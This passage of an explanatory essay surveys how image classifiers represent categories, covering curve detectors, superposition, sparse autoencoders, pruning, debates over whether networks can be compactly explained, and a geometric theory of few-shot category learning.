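The best evidence came from ten units in an early layer called 3b. Each responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels at one orientation, and together they cover most orientations. The training labels named only objects, so the network was not directly trained to detect curves.

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined one of these units. They had a program alter an image until the unit responded as strongly as possible, and this produced curves every time. Cammarata also sorted more than 800 pictures by hand, without seeing how the unit had responded to them. The pictures that excited it strongly nearly always showed a curve in the expected orientation. Many of them were pictures of clocks, but the group traced the response to the curve of the clock face.

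The weak responses are harder to interpret. The unit responds in 11 per cent of cases, usually weakly, and often to pictures that Cammarata had labelled as having no curve. Some of these turned out to contain faint curves he had missed. When the group weighted each response by its strength, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the total. They blame the rest on labelling errors and noisy pictures. Barely visible changes to a drawn curve can also shift the unit's response by several standard deviations. The name "curve detector" therefore describes what excites the unit most, but isn't enough to predict exactly how it will respond to a given picture.

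### Building the detectors by hand

The weights show how the units work. Each unit takes much of its input from simpler curve units in the previous layer, through a five-by-five grid of weights. The positive weights lie along an arc, so the unit adds up evidence for small pieces of curve in the right places. Pieces that bend the opposite way lower the total.

Suppose five positions along the arc each have a weight of 1, and the unit's constant is −3. A full arc activates all five positions, so the output is max(0, 5 − 3) = 2. A straight line that activates only two of them gives max(0, 2 − 3) = 0.

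*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) tested this description by using it to build curve detectors, with weights set by hand instead of trained. On drawn curves, the hand-built detectors approximated the trained ones across a range of radii and orientations. They handled colour and texture less well.

This is much better evidence than a label on a unit, since a description that left out something essential would have produced a poor detector. But a close match on drawn curves doesn't guarantee one on photographs. Olah and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't understand the role of many smaller weights in the trained units.

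### A car, and a unit for cats and cars

Later layers combine such parts into objects. One unit in layer 4c responds to cars, and its three strongest inputs come from units that respond to windows, wheels and car bodies. The weights favour windows near the top of the area the unit covers and wheels near the bottom. This is a readable description of a car but not a definition, since a bus also fits it and a car without wheels doesn't.

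In the next layer, the network spreads the car signal over several units that respond mainly to dogs, instead of keeping one unit for cars. Another unit responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. The images that activate it most contain whiskers and eyes, furry legs, or shiny car fronts. Olah and colleagues looked for something these have in common and found nothing.

They attribute such mixed units to what they call superposition, in which a network spreads each feature over many units, presumably to fit in more features than it has units. In an invented example of how this could work, a network has only two units, A and B, but has to register cats, boats and cars. It uses A for cats and B for boats, and registers a car by setting A to 0.6 and B to 0.8. The next layer measures the evidence for a car as 0.6 × A + 0.8 × B.

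| Picture | A (evidence for a cat) | B (evidence for a boat) | Evidence for a car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Boat | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Car | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Cat and boat | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |

If the next layer discards any value below 0.9, it classifies the first three pictures correctly. A researcher who examined unit A alone would see it respond to both cats and cars for no apparent reason. The arrangement fails when a cat and a boat appear together, because the network then detects a car that isn't there. Superposition therefore works best for features that seldom occur together.

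### Separating the mixtures

If features lie in directions across several units, researchers need to find the directions. The sparse autoencoders that pick out attributes such as baldness in face embeddings are a way of doing this. Training looks for a set of directions *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, and for each picture a set of amounts *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on, none of them negative, that make this error small:

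error = |*x* − (*f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …)|² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

Here *x* is the list of the units' outputs. The first part of the error measures how badly the directions reproduce *x*. The second part penalises a large total of the amounts, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

In the example, either 1 of "car" or 0.6 of "cat" plus 0.8 of "boat" reproduces the car's outputs, (0.6, 0.8), exactly. The totals are 1 and 1.4, so the penalty correctly favours "car". For the picture of a cat and a boat, with outputs (1, 1), the correct description is 1 of "cat" plus 1 of "boat", a total of 2. But 1.25 of "car" plus 0.25 of "cat" gives the same outputs with a total of only 1.5, so the penalty favours this description even though the picture contains no car. A sparse autoencoder can therefore separate mixed units and still misdescribe unusual pictures.

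Researchers have since applied the method to InceptionV1's early layers. With the autoencoders, they found more curve detectors, which fill some of the gaps that Cammarata and colleagues had noticed in the range of angles the curve units cover. They also split some of the mixed units into purer parts.

Other evidence also suggests that single units are the wrong thing to study. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) reviews studies in which how selectively units responded mattered much less to a network's performance than neuroscientists had assumed. Networks with very selective units sometimes performed worse.

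### Small patches and invisible cues

The car unit suggests that the network recognises an object by finding its parts in the right arrangement. In 2019 Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge showed that a classifier can do well without using the arrangement of parts. Their network, BagNet, scores each small patch of a photograph separately and averages the scores, so the positions of the patches don't affect the result. With patches 33 pixels wide, about a seventh of the picture's width, the correct label was among its five highest-scoring labels 87.6 per cent of the time.

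This shows that ImageNet is an easier test than it looks, since a patch of fur or feathers is often enough to identify the animal. InceptionV1 is a different network, though, and the weights into its car unit depend on position, so the result doesn't show that InceptionV1 ignores arrangement. Other tests in the same period did suggest that standard classifiers relied heavily on texture. Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined, for instance, a cat's outline with an elephant's skin. People nearly always classified these pictures by the outline, while the networks usually used the skin.

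Larger networks have since become more like people on this test. In 2023 Google researchers reported that a network with 22 billion weights went by shape 87 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for people. The preference for texture was therefore a feature of particular networks and their training, not of machine recognition in general. Misleading cues remain a problem, though. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, describes classifiers that recognised cows much more reliably on grass than on a beach. Medical networks similarly pick up accidental cues from a hospital's equipment.

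Andrew Ilyas and colleagues reported something stranger, also in 2019. Engineers already knew that they could change a photograph too slightly for people to notice and make a network confidently give the wrong label. Most regarded this as a flaw in the networks. Ilyas's group suspected that the changes contained real information, and tested this as follows:

1. They took a collection of small photographs in ten categories, such as dogs, cats and ships.
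2. They picked a new category at random for each photograph and altered it slightly until a trained network gave that label. A picture might still look like a dog to anyone, but the network called it a cat.
3. They relabelled every photograph with its new category, so that to a person nearly all the labels looked wrong.
4. They trained a new network on these pictures, then tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

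The new network got 63 per cent right, compared with 95 per cent after normal training and 10 per cent for guessing. It had apparently learned to recognise cats from pictures that didn't look like them. The slight changes must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats and predict the label, though people don't notice them.

In 2023, however, Ang Li and colleagues found that such patterns are far less useful to networks trained in other ways, for instance without labels, so they may partly reflect how ordinary classifiers learn. The same year, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues showed people pairs of slightly altered pictures and asked which looked more like a cat. People chose the one altered towards "cat" somewhat more often than chance, so the patterns aren't entirely meaningless to people. But Nguyen reports that pictures that fool networks in this way are still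 easy to construct, and hard to characterise or prevent.

This is a serious difficulty for anyone trying to describe a classifier. A researcher usually labels a unit or direction by looking at the pictures that activate it most. If those pictures share both a pattern she can see and one she can't, her label will mention only the visible one. A network built from her labels would then lose whatever the invisible pattern contributed.

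### Why the weights may not compress

Lillicrap and Kording, who contrasted the hundred or so lines of code that define a network with the millions of weights it learns, expected the whole project to run into trouble for a more general reason. Their argument that no one can shorten those weights into something a person could follow has roughly four steps:

1. To understand a system, people need a compact description of it.
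2. Most of the information in a trained network comes from the world, not from the code.
3. Much of that information consists of peculiarities. Balloons, for example, are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them. Nobody could derive this from a principle.
4. So any description that works as well as the network must be long, and any short one must work much worse.

They also reject a comparison with physics. A physicist can ignore the individual atoms in a gas and describe it by its temperature and pressure, because the atoms are interchangeable and their past soon stops affecting what they do. But each cell in a brain may be unique, and what it does may depend on events as far back as birth. Their argument about networks suggests that no such summary could also be used to recognise things.

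The evidence comes from attempts to train small networks to copy large ones. Networks for ImageNet couldn't readily work with fewer than about 100,000 adjustable numbers. Reading that many aloud at one a second would take 28 hours and wouldn't explain how the network classifies images. Human recognition may be even harder to summarise, because people know roughly 30,000 categories of object, compared with 1,000 in ImageNet.

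The third step is the most open to question, because the amount that people know about balloons doesn't show how much of it they need to recognise one. Someone can tell a balloon from an apple by sight without knowing about clowns, and a network trained on labelled photographs can use only what is visible in them, though that could still be a great deal.

The first step depends on what the description is for. Lillicrap and Kording value short descriptions partly because engineers can vary them to build new systems. The hundred lines of code serve that purpose well, but they don't help a doctor who wants to know why a network classified one scan as abnormal. A longer description of one part of the network might be more useful to her.

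### How much researchers can cut away

Pruning can test the fourth step. Researchers delete the connections that contribute least in a trained network and check what still works. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) combined pruning with the study of circuits to isolate the part of a network that produces a given feature.

Later studies have done the same for whole categories. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* uses circuit substitution accuracy, which reflects how well the remaining circuit can replace the network's original output for a category. With a median of 5 per cent of the connections, the circuits reached 85 per cent of the full network's score. Andrade (2025) set a stricter target on the same kind of measure. On new images, the circuits kept 90.9 per cent of the full network's score, at an average sparsity of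 45.3 per cent. If sparsity has its usual meaning, the share of connections removed, just over half remained.

The network can therefore keep most of its ability to recognise one category after heavy cuts, which counts against the idea that every weight matters to everything the network does. But the cuts don't make the network readable. In a network with ten million connections, 5 per cent is still 500,000. A person doing one multiplication a second would need almost six days without sleep to use each of those connections once, and the result would cover only one category.

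The overlap between circuits for different categories also ranges from less than 1 per cent to more than 99 per cent, so a description of one circuit could cover much of another or almost none of it.

All these percentages are hard to interpret because a circuit can score higher than the full network. In the study with the 5 per cent figure, removing connections often raised accuracy at first. At its peak, with a median of 13.3 per cent of the connections left, accuracy reached a median of 188 per cent of the full network's score. The researchers suggest that pathways for different categories interfere with one another, and that the full network needs inhibition to settle between them. If so, a circuit that outscores the full network works differently from it. A high score shows that a circuit is useful, but not that it works as the full network does.

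The number of connections is also a poor measure of how long a description has to be. The ten curve detectors have thousands of weights between them, but they are roughly rotated copies of one design, so it is enough to describe one and say that the others are the same at different angles. Pruning can't shorten a description this way, because it only removes connections and doesn't detect patterns among those that remain.

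### The case for expecting an explanation

In a reply to Lillicrap and Kording, Lindsay agrees that nothing guarantees a satisfying description of a trained network, but thinks it reasonable to expect one shorter than a full list of the weights. She also asks researchers to test any description experimentally, because a false one can feel as satisfying as a true one. They should use the description to predict the effect of a change to the network, then make the change. The hand-built curve detectors are close to a test of this kind.

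In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) turn the hope for short explanations into something researchers could measure. In their view, a good explanation divides the network into parts that can be described separately, and these descriptions must combine into a correct description of the whole. This rules out two common failures: describing a network's answers correctly without knowing how it produces them, and giving its parts plausible names that don't match what they do.

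Many explanations could pass that test, so Gauderis and colleagues prefer the shortest one that is accurate enough. They suggest searching for it by rearranging a network into simpler parts without changing what it does. Suppose a network names the animal in a picture and its colour, choosing from 20 animals and 10 colours. A description that treats each combination separately needs 200 entries. If someone can separate the part that handles animals from the part that handles colours, 30 are enough.

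A shorter description can be harder to follow, because people may struggle to name the new parts. Gauderis and colleagues therefore accept a rearrangement only if it shortens the description of the parts and their connections by more than it increases the difficulty of interpreting them. Nobody can measure that difficulty directly, since it depends on what the reader already knows, so the researchers propose measures of simplicity that favour what people tend to find readable, such as few connections and a clear hierarchy.

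The researchers expect the simplest parts to be ones that people can understand because of a 2025 conjecture called the weak principle of explanatory optimism. Roughly, it holds that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a system that has learned, at least implicitly, to explain its subject. The intuition is that a network and a person who deal with the same world will exploit the same regularities, so the network will be made of parts that people also use.

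The car unit fits this well. The patterns Ilyas's group found don't, because the network exploited regularities that people hardly notice. A defender could reply that the principle covers only the most important behaviour, but unless someone says in advance which behaviour is important, no result could count against it. The framework doesn't assume the principle is true. If researchers use a suitable measure of simplicity and no rearrangement makes a network simpler, they should conclude that its parts have no simpler interpretation. In practice they could never be sure they had tried every rearrangement.

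### Does understanding mean compressing?

Both sides in this dispute assume that understanding and short descriptions go together. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) examines that assumption. Some computer scientists and mathematicians hold that to understand something is just to compress it. Johannes Kepler, for example, reduced Tycho Brahe's thick catalogue of planetary positions, recorded over two decades, to three laws.

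In symbols, a model *M* compresses a set of data *D* if

*L*(*M*) + *L*(*D* | *M*) < *L*(*D*)

where *L* is length in bits. *L*(*M*) is the length of the model, and *L*(*D* | *M*) is the length of whatever the model fails to predict and someone still has to record.

But a stenographer could also have shortened Brahe's catalogue by writing it in shorthand, without learning anything about planets. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that compression is a by-product of understanding. Someone who understands a subject has a mental model of how its parts are connected, so they can predict new cases and don't need to store them. The stenographer also has a model, but it is a model of Brahe's notation rather than of the planets.

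The shortest description may also be hard to use. Logicians can define "and", "or" and "not" using a single symbol that means "not both". This shortens the vocabulary but turns "A or B" into "not both (not both A and A) and (not both B and B)". A fully compressed image classifier could be just as hard to read.

On this account, people's theories are short mainly for social reasons. Memory is limited, but people also have to show others that they can be trusted and teach them what they know, and a few clear principles make both easier. Training rewards a classifier only for correct answers, so Queloz and Beckmann expect networks to develop what they call opaque understanding, which allows good predictions but is too complex to pass on.

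They also consider the objection that some understanding can't be put into principles at all, with the experienced chick sexer as a possible example. They reply that a sexer's model may be tacit and still be compressed, since she doesn't store every bird she has seen. Chick sexing supports them more than they say, because it also shows that an ability can seem impossible to explain until someone finds the right instructions. Our failure to explain an ability now is therefore weak evidence that it can never be explained.

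In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) says that understanding requires an internal model that tracks real regularities, connects reliably with the thing it represents, and supports good predictions. He argues that networks often meet this standard, but that their understanding is fractured. Their internal variables don't match the natural ones for the subject, and their competence is spread over many fragments that each work locally, instead of following from a few principles.

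The mathematics of a common type of network helps to explain why. Because each unit cuts off its weighted sum at zero, the network as a whole consists of flat pieces joined at their edges. Take a network with one input *x* and two units:

output = max(0, *x*) − 2 × max(0, *x* − 1)

When *x* is below 0, the output is 0. Between 0 and 1 it equals *x*, and above 1 it equals 2 − *x*. Two units have produced three simple rules. In a large network of this type that takes photographs as input, the rule for any one picture and others very close to it is a single weighted sum of brightness values. Anyone can write that sum down, but another picture may fall under a different rule, with different weights, and the number of rules is enormous.

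How far the pieces form a larger pattern depends on the data. Freeborn recalls a 2017 experiment in which networks learned to reproduce random labels for their training pictures. Networks of the same design generalised well when the labels were real. There is no rule to find in a network that has memorised random labels. To label new photographs correctly, a network must have learned some regularity, but it may not be a short one.

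### What each view predicts

The views lead to different expectations about future work on networks like InceptionV1.

| View | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Incompressibility (Lillicrap and Kording) | Any description short enough to follow will classify much worse than the network, and each added rule will help a little | A short description that classifies nearly as well |
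| Explanatory optimism (Gauderis and colleagues) | Better ways of dividing up networks will find parts that people can name and that reproduce most of the important behaviour | Repeated failure to find such parts in networks that work well |
| Opaque understanding (Queloz and Beckmann) | Networks trained only for accuracy will be hard to explain | Training for accuracy alone that regularly produces short, teachable principles |
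| Fractured understanding (Freeborn) | Explanations will work for some kinds of picture and fail to extend to others | A few principles that cover most of what a network does |

These predictions are partly compatible. A network could be opaque because its training didn't reward clarity, and still have parts that better methods would reveal. If Queloz and Beckmann are right about the cause, engineers might also get more readable networks by rewarding simplicity during training, though by Lillicrap and Kording's argument those networks would be less accurate.

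Lillicrap and Kording suggested that a language for describing trained networks would succeed if it let a programmer write an image classifier without training it. Cammarata's group did this for the curve detectors, whose inputs are lines and smaller curves. To do it for the car unit, a programmer would also have to write down what activates the units for windows, wheels and car bodies, and then what activates each of the units that feed into those.

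## A mathematical theory of learning a category from few examples

A coati is a ring-tailed mammal with a long nose, and a numbat is a banded anteater with a bushy tail. Most people need only a picture or two of each to tell them apart. *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning* (Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky, 2022) proposes a theory of how well someone can learn a new category from so few examples. Like Nosofsky's formula, the theory has no terms for particular features such as noses or tails, and it is meant to hold for every category. It takes embeddings as given and describes how easy they make it to learn a new category, without explaining how a network or a brain produces them.

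### Two clouds and their averages

Each photograph of a coati is a point in the embedding space, and together the points form a cloud. Using the prototype rule from the rock experiments, the learner averages a few examples of each animal and assigns a new photograph to the animal whose average is closer. With two categories, this is a single weighted sum, so one brain cell could carry it out by adjusting its connections to the visual cortex. Sorscher and colleagues assume that the space stays the same while the cell learns.

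This learner can go wrong because the average of a few coatis may be far from the true centre of the cloud. Even if it knew both centres exactly, some coatis might still lie closer to the numbats' centre. The theory combines both sources of error in one signal-to-noise ratio, or SNR. For photographs of category *a*, when the learner has seen *m* examples each of *a* and *b*,

error = 1 − Φ(SNR)

SNR = ½ × [*S* + (*R*_b²/*R*_a² − 1)/*m*] / √[(1/*D* + *O*_b)/*m* + *O*_a]

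As with the retinas, Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *z*. An SNR of 0 means an error of 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing, and an SNR of 2 means about 2 per cent. The other symbols describe the clouds:

- *R*_a² and *R*_b² are the sizes of the clouds, measured as the average squared distance of a category's points from its centre.
- *S*, the signal, is the squared distance between the two centres, divided by *R*_a².
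- *D*, the dimension, is roughly the number of directions in which the points of *a* spread out.
- *O*_a and *O*_b are the overlaps of signal and noise, which measure how much each cloud spreads along the line between the centres.

To calculate *D*, one measures the variance *v* of the cloud in each direction:

*D* = (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + …)² / (*v*₁² + *v*₂² + …)

A cloud that spreads equally in ten directions has a *D* of 10. A cloud with a variance of 9 in one direction and 1 in another has a *D* of 100/82, or about 1.2, because most of its spread is in one direction.

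Suppose the coati and numbat clouds are the same size, *S* is 0.5, *D* is 25, and both overlaps are 0.01. With one example of each animal,

SNR = ½ × 0.5 / √(0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.25 / 0.245 = 1.02

and the learner gets 15 per cent of coatis wrong. With five examples of each,

SNR = 0.25 / √(0.05/5 + 0.01) = 0.25 / 0.141 = 1.77

and the error falls to 4 per cent. The table also shows what would happen if the coatis spread over 100 dimensions and nothing else changed. (The formula keeps only the dominant terms of a longer one, so all these figures are approximate.)

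| Examples of each animal | Error if *D* = 25 | Error if *D* = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 7% |
| 5 | 4% | 2% |
| Unlimited | 0.6% | 0.6% |

A category is easier to learn from few examples when it varies in more ways. If coatis vary along only a few dimensions, the distance between a new coati and the example depends heavily on chance. Chance differences tend to cancel out over many dimensions, so most coatis are then about equally far from the example. Averaging many examples also removes this element of chance, so the advantage of having more dimensions disappears as the number of examples, *m*, grows.

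The error never reaches zero in this example, because *O*_a is not divided by *m*. A learner that took account of the clouds' shapes as well as their centres could do better with many examples. Sorscher and colleagues found that the usual alternatives to averaging did no better than it with only a few examples.

The term with the two sizes makes the learner more accurate on one category than the other in some pairs. Suppose the learner has one example each of *a* and *b*, *R*_a² is 1, *R*_b² is 0.2, and the squared distance between the centres is 0.5. A new member of *a* has an average squared distance of 1 + 1 = 2 from the example of its own category and 0.5 + 1 + 0.2 = 1.7 from the example of the other, so it will usually be closer to the wrong one. Sorscher and colleagues found real pairs like this. After one example each of two flowers, prairie gentian and plumbago, their learner got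 87 per cent of the prairie gentians right but only 44 per cent of the plumbagos, which is worse than guessing.

### Tests on a network and on monkeys

The main test used ResNet50, a network trained on the 1,000 standard ImageNet categories. Sorscher and colleagues picked 1,000 other categories from a larger version of ImageNet, took 500 photographs of each, and tested the learner on every pair of categories. Its average accuracy was 92.0 per cent with one example per category and 98.6 per cent with five. With five examples, accuracy was only 66 per cent when the learner used raw pixels instead of the embeddings, and 56 per cent when it used embeddings from a network with random weights.

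For each pair, the group measured the clouds and compared the error the formula predicted with the learner's actual error. They called the agreement excellent, both for pairs that are hard to tell apart, such as two kinds of gull, and for easy ones, such as a gull and a pizza. They show the agreement in plots but don't summarise it in a single statistic.

The accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the learner had only two categories to choose from, whereas people and programs in the Omniglot test chose among 20. (The theory has a version for more than two categories, which depends on the same properties of the clouds.) Sorscher and colleagues also measured each cloud using 500 photographs that somebody had already sorted. The formula can explain why plumbagos are hard to learn from one example, but someone who has only one example can't use it to predict how hard they will be.

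The group also used recordings that other researchers had made from macaques looking at 3,200 pictures of 64 computer-generated objects, such as bears, cows and elephants, on random backgrounds. With five examples of each object, the learner was right 84 per cent of the time when it used 168 recording sites in the inferotemporal cortex, which contains the face patches. With 88 sites in V4, an earlier stage of the visual system, it was right 69 per cent of the time. On the same pictures, it was right 80 per cent of the time with AlexNet's embeddings and 93 per cent with ResNet50's. The formula again predicted the errors well across the pairs of objects.

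A program rather than the monkeys did the learning in this test, so Rossion and Taubert's objection to the face code applies here too. A computer may extract information from cells that the animal uses for something else. Sorscher and colleagues proposed experiments that could settle whether people learn by averaging. If they do, they should make the same lopsided mistakes as the program when learning pairs like the two flowers, and improve with extra examples at the rate the formula predicts.

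The learner can also use the names of new categories instead of pictures. The group took word embeddings from a program that had learned them from which words occur together in English text. They then found the rotation, shift and change of scale that best matched the embeddings of the names of the 1,000 familiar categories to the centres of their clouds. The same map turned the name of a new category into a point that could stand in for the average of the examples. Using only the names of two new categories gave an accuracy of 93.4 per cent, slightly better than using one picture of each. The point from a name was usually further from the true centre than a single picture was, but the line between two such points ran in a direction along which the clouds varied less.

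### Prototypes and exemplars again

The theory also bears on the dispute over whether people store averages or single examples. Sorscher and colleagues compared averaging with a simple exemplar rule, which gives a new photograph the label of the nearest remembered one. They varied the number of dimensions by keeping only the directions in which the clouds varied most. For the exemplar rule to win, the number of examples has to grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. In their network, the two rules drew level at about

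*m* = e^(*D*/10)

The threshold is 7 examples of each category with 20 dimensions, and 55 with 40, which fits the simulations by Battleday's group. For the rock learners, with nine photographs of each type and 13 dimensions, the formula predicts fewer mistakes from the exemplar rule, though the 10 in the formula comes from one network and may be wrong for people. Even if the 10 is right, the formula only predicts which rule would make fewer mistakes, and people may not use that rule.

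### The same accuracy by different routes

St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2025), in *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, tested the formula on brain scans of eight people who had each looked at 9,000 to 10,000 photographs. They sorted the photographs into 12 broad categories, such as food, vehicles and sport, and used 580 patterns of brain activity for each category. With an extra term for how far the two clouds vary in the same directions, the formula predicted the error when learning from five examples extremely accurately. To cover more categories, they used a network that had learned to predict brain activity from the photographs, and tested the formula on about a million pairs of categories in the network's output.

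The formula held for both brains and networks, but the clouds changed differently in each. Along the human visual system, categories become easier to learn mainly because their centres move apart, even though the dimension of the clouds tends to fall. In the early layers of the networks, the dimension grows and the distance between centres contributes little. In the monkey recordings, the dimension falls until V4 and then rises again, but St-Yves and colleagues found no late rise in people. They suggest the difference could come from the species, from how researchers divide up the brain, or from the scanner, which averages over many cells at each point.

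They also found that the parts of the formula are not fully independent. Across brain regions and network layers, the distance between centres and the dimension together accounted for 97 per cent of the variation in overlap. Where the average distance was larger, the average dimension was usually smaller, so their effects partly cancelled out. Among the higher regions of the human visual system, the clouds were almost equally easy to learn even though their shapes differed considerably. So we can infer little about how a particular brain or network has arranged its categories from a correct prediction of its error.

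Other researchers have applied the formula beyond single objects, to networks that learn abstract rules relating the pictures in a puzzle. Each rule has its own cloud, and *Unraveling the geometry of visual relational reasoning* (2025) reports that the formula accurately predicts errors on rules the networks were not trained on.

*Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities* (2026) examines where the errors come from. In its theory, a category's points spread unevenly around their centre, and the part of the spread that matters for classification lies along the directions of the category's own centre and those of a few rivals. When the researchers broke this alignment but preserved the rest of the geometry, the prototype rule made almost no errors. This suggests that a category's difficulty depends less on how much its members vary than on whether they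 vary along those directions.

### No learner is good at everything

Sorscher and colleagues' learner succeeds because the network already places coatis close to one another. Three mathematical results limit how far any learner could dispense with such help.

The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996, implies that no way of learning beats guessing when averaged over all possible categories. Suppose a factory makes four kinds of button (shiny or dull, thick or thin), and each kind comes from either the old mould or the new one. That gives 16 possible ways to assign moulds to kinds. A trainee learns the right answers for three kinds and has to guess the fourth. Two of the 16 assignments fit what she has learned, but they disagree about the fourth kind, so any answer she gives is right under only one of them. This is true whichever three answers she was given, so every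 trainee averages 50 per cent on the fourth kind over the 16 assignments.

The theorem assumes that all assignments count equally and that the test includes only kinds the learner hasn't seen. The first assumption probably doesn't hold for real categories, because they are nothing like a random choice from all the possible ones. Most conceivable ways to label photographs would give different labels to two pictures that differ by one barely visible dot, whereas a coati is still a coati when the light changes. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that natural images and sounds share other statistical patterns, including similar structure at large and small scales. The theorem allows a learner that relies on such patterns to do much better than chance on real categories, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular learner will.

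Every successful learner must therefore favour some patterns over others before it sees any examples of a new category. The program-learning model of handwriting favours shapes that a pen can easily make, and the teacher who used transduction had to assume that cases form clumps. The theorem also gives some support to the argument that people could not have learned the word "cruel" if cruel acts had nothing in common. If people called acts cruel as if at random, nobody could do better than guess which new acts the word applied to. McDowell could still reply that what the acts have in common is how people respond to them.

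Satosi Watanabe proved in 1969 that any two things share equally many properties, provided that every combination of properties counts as a property and all of them count equally. For example, two swans and a duckling form eight possible groups, counting the empty group and the group of all three. The two swans are both in two of these groups, the pair of swans and the group of all three. A swan and the duckling are also both in two. With *n* things, any two share 2ⁿ⁻² of the 2ⁿ groups, so by this count a duckling is as similar to a swan as another swan is.

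Denying that "being the first swan or the duckling" is a genuine property means giving some properties more weight than others, which Watanabe's theorem does not allow. Medin and Murphy made a similar point about the endless properties that a plum shares with a lawnmower. The result need not hold for real categories, because eyes, brains and trained networks don't weigh all properties equally. In an embedding, distances reflect these weights. The theorem only rules out explaining those distances by similarity alone, because without weights every pair of objects would be equally similar.

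### The price of predicting everything

*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) describes a limit on prediction that applies even to orderly data. Legg studied programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and predict the next digit. A program learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. He measured the complexity of a sequence or a predictor by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

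For any predictor, one can construct a sequence that it always gets wrong by running the predictor and writing down the opposite digit each time. Take a predictor that starts with 0 and afterwards predicts that the last digit will repeat. It first predicts 0, so the sequence begins with 1. It then predicts 1, so the next digit is 0. The result is 101010…, a simple pattern that a child could continue.

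The contrary sequence contradicts every prediction the predictor makes. The program that writes it consists of the predictor and a few extra lines, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. Since the predictor can't learn this sequence, a predictor that learns every sequence up to a certain complexity must have a contrary sequence more complex than that. The predictor must therefore be at least about as complex as the most complex sequences it is sure to learn, and no program can learn every computable sequence.

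This result assumes that both the predictor and the sequences come from ordinary computer programs. It would hold even in a perfectly orderly world, because it doesn't average over all patterns or require that they count equally. It also applies to categories, because the right answers for a list of items form such a sequence. The hundred or so lines of code that Lillicrap and Kording admired must fail to learn some patterns that are hardly more complex than the code.

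But the theorem limits only predictors that must learn *every* sequence up to some level of complexity. Legg also showed that a very simple predictor can learn some sequences at every level of complexity. For example, one that always predicts 0 makes no more mistakes once a sequence becomes all 0s, however complicated its beginning. A short theory of learning could therefore cover all the categories people actually use, as long as it isn't meant to cover every category that could be defined.

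### Whether deep learning will have a theory

Simon and colleagues think a theory of that more modest kind is emerging. They call it learning mechanics because they expect it to resemble physics, and they hope to use it to predict the average course of a network's training without tracking each weight. They argue that nothing about training is hidden, since researchers can record every weight at every step, and that the difficulty comes from how many parts interact.

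One of Simon and colleagues' examples is the learning rate, which sets how far each training step shifts the weights. The best rate normally changes with the width of a network, so engineers had to search for it again whenever they built a larger one. A mathematical analysis of very wide networks led to a way of scaling the settings that keeps the best rate nearly constant, so engineers can now find it on a small network and use it on a large one. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that this works better in practice than the theory can explain, since real networks are far narrower than the ones it describes.

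Simon and colleagues also reply to the objection that decades of work have produced no theory. They answer that networks worth explaining are recent, and that major sciences have usually taken decades to develop. Another objection is that today's theories cover only very simple networks. They agree that extending these theories to large language models will take a long time, but point out that partial theories, like the one about learning rates, are already useful.

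On the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, *quick paper review there will be a scientific theory of deep* doubts that current theoretical work is as useful as Simon and colleagues claim. A commenter on the review adds that the field also had plenty of sophisticated mathematics in 2016, which turned out to be even less suited to real networks. A participant in the forum's discussion of *the paper that killed deep learning theory* wants more research on theory, but thinks learning mechanics has lowered its ambitions so far "as to be uninteresting". In this participant's view, a theory that explained large parts of deep learning should offer a clear new insight comparable to relativity.

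The work on learning rates shows that the theory is useful, but the critics are right that its aims are limited. For recognition, these limits matter more than the dispute over usefulness, because Simon and colleagues accept them. They invite sceptics to try writing down a function that tells dogs from cats using pixel values, and remark that people invented deep learning because this is so hard. They don't expect learning mechanics to answer questions about meaning by itself, and leave it to interpretability researchers to describe what particular networks have learned. Even if learning mechanics achieved everything they hope for, it would be a theory of learning in the opening section's sense, and would not explain what makes something look like a cat.

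It might, however, explain why the space is arranged as it is, which Sorscher and colleagues take for granted. Their formula describes only how quickly a learner can pick up a category in a given space. Training is clearly responsible for much of the arrangement, since the network with random weights did little better than guessing, and networks trained on more categories were better at learning new ones. But training can only arrange photographs according to regularities that the photographs contain. Simon and colleagues therefore say that the field needs a theory of data as well as a theory of networks, and they list it among the open problems.

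There are some signs that such a theory is possible. Networks with different designs and training often arrange things similarly, and Simon and colleagues cite evidence that this similarity comes from structure in the data. They also warn that how similar two networks appear depends heavily on how researchers compare them. For now, the formula can explain why five pictures are enough if coatis and numbats lie far enough apart, but someone still has to measure that distance.
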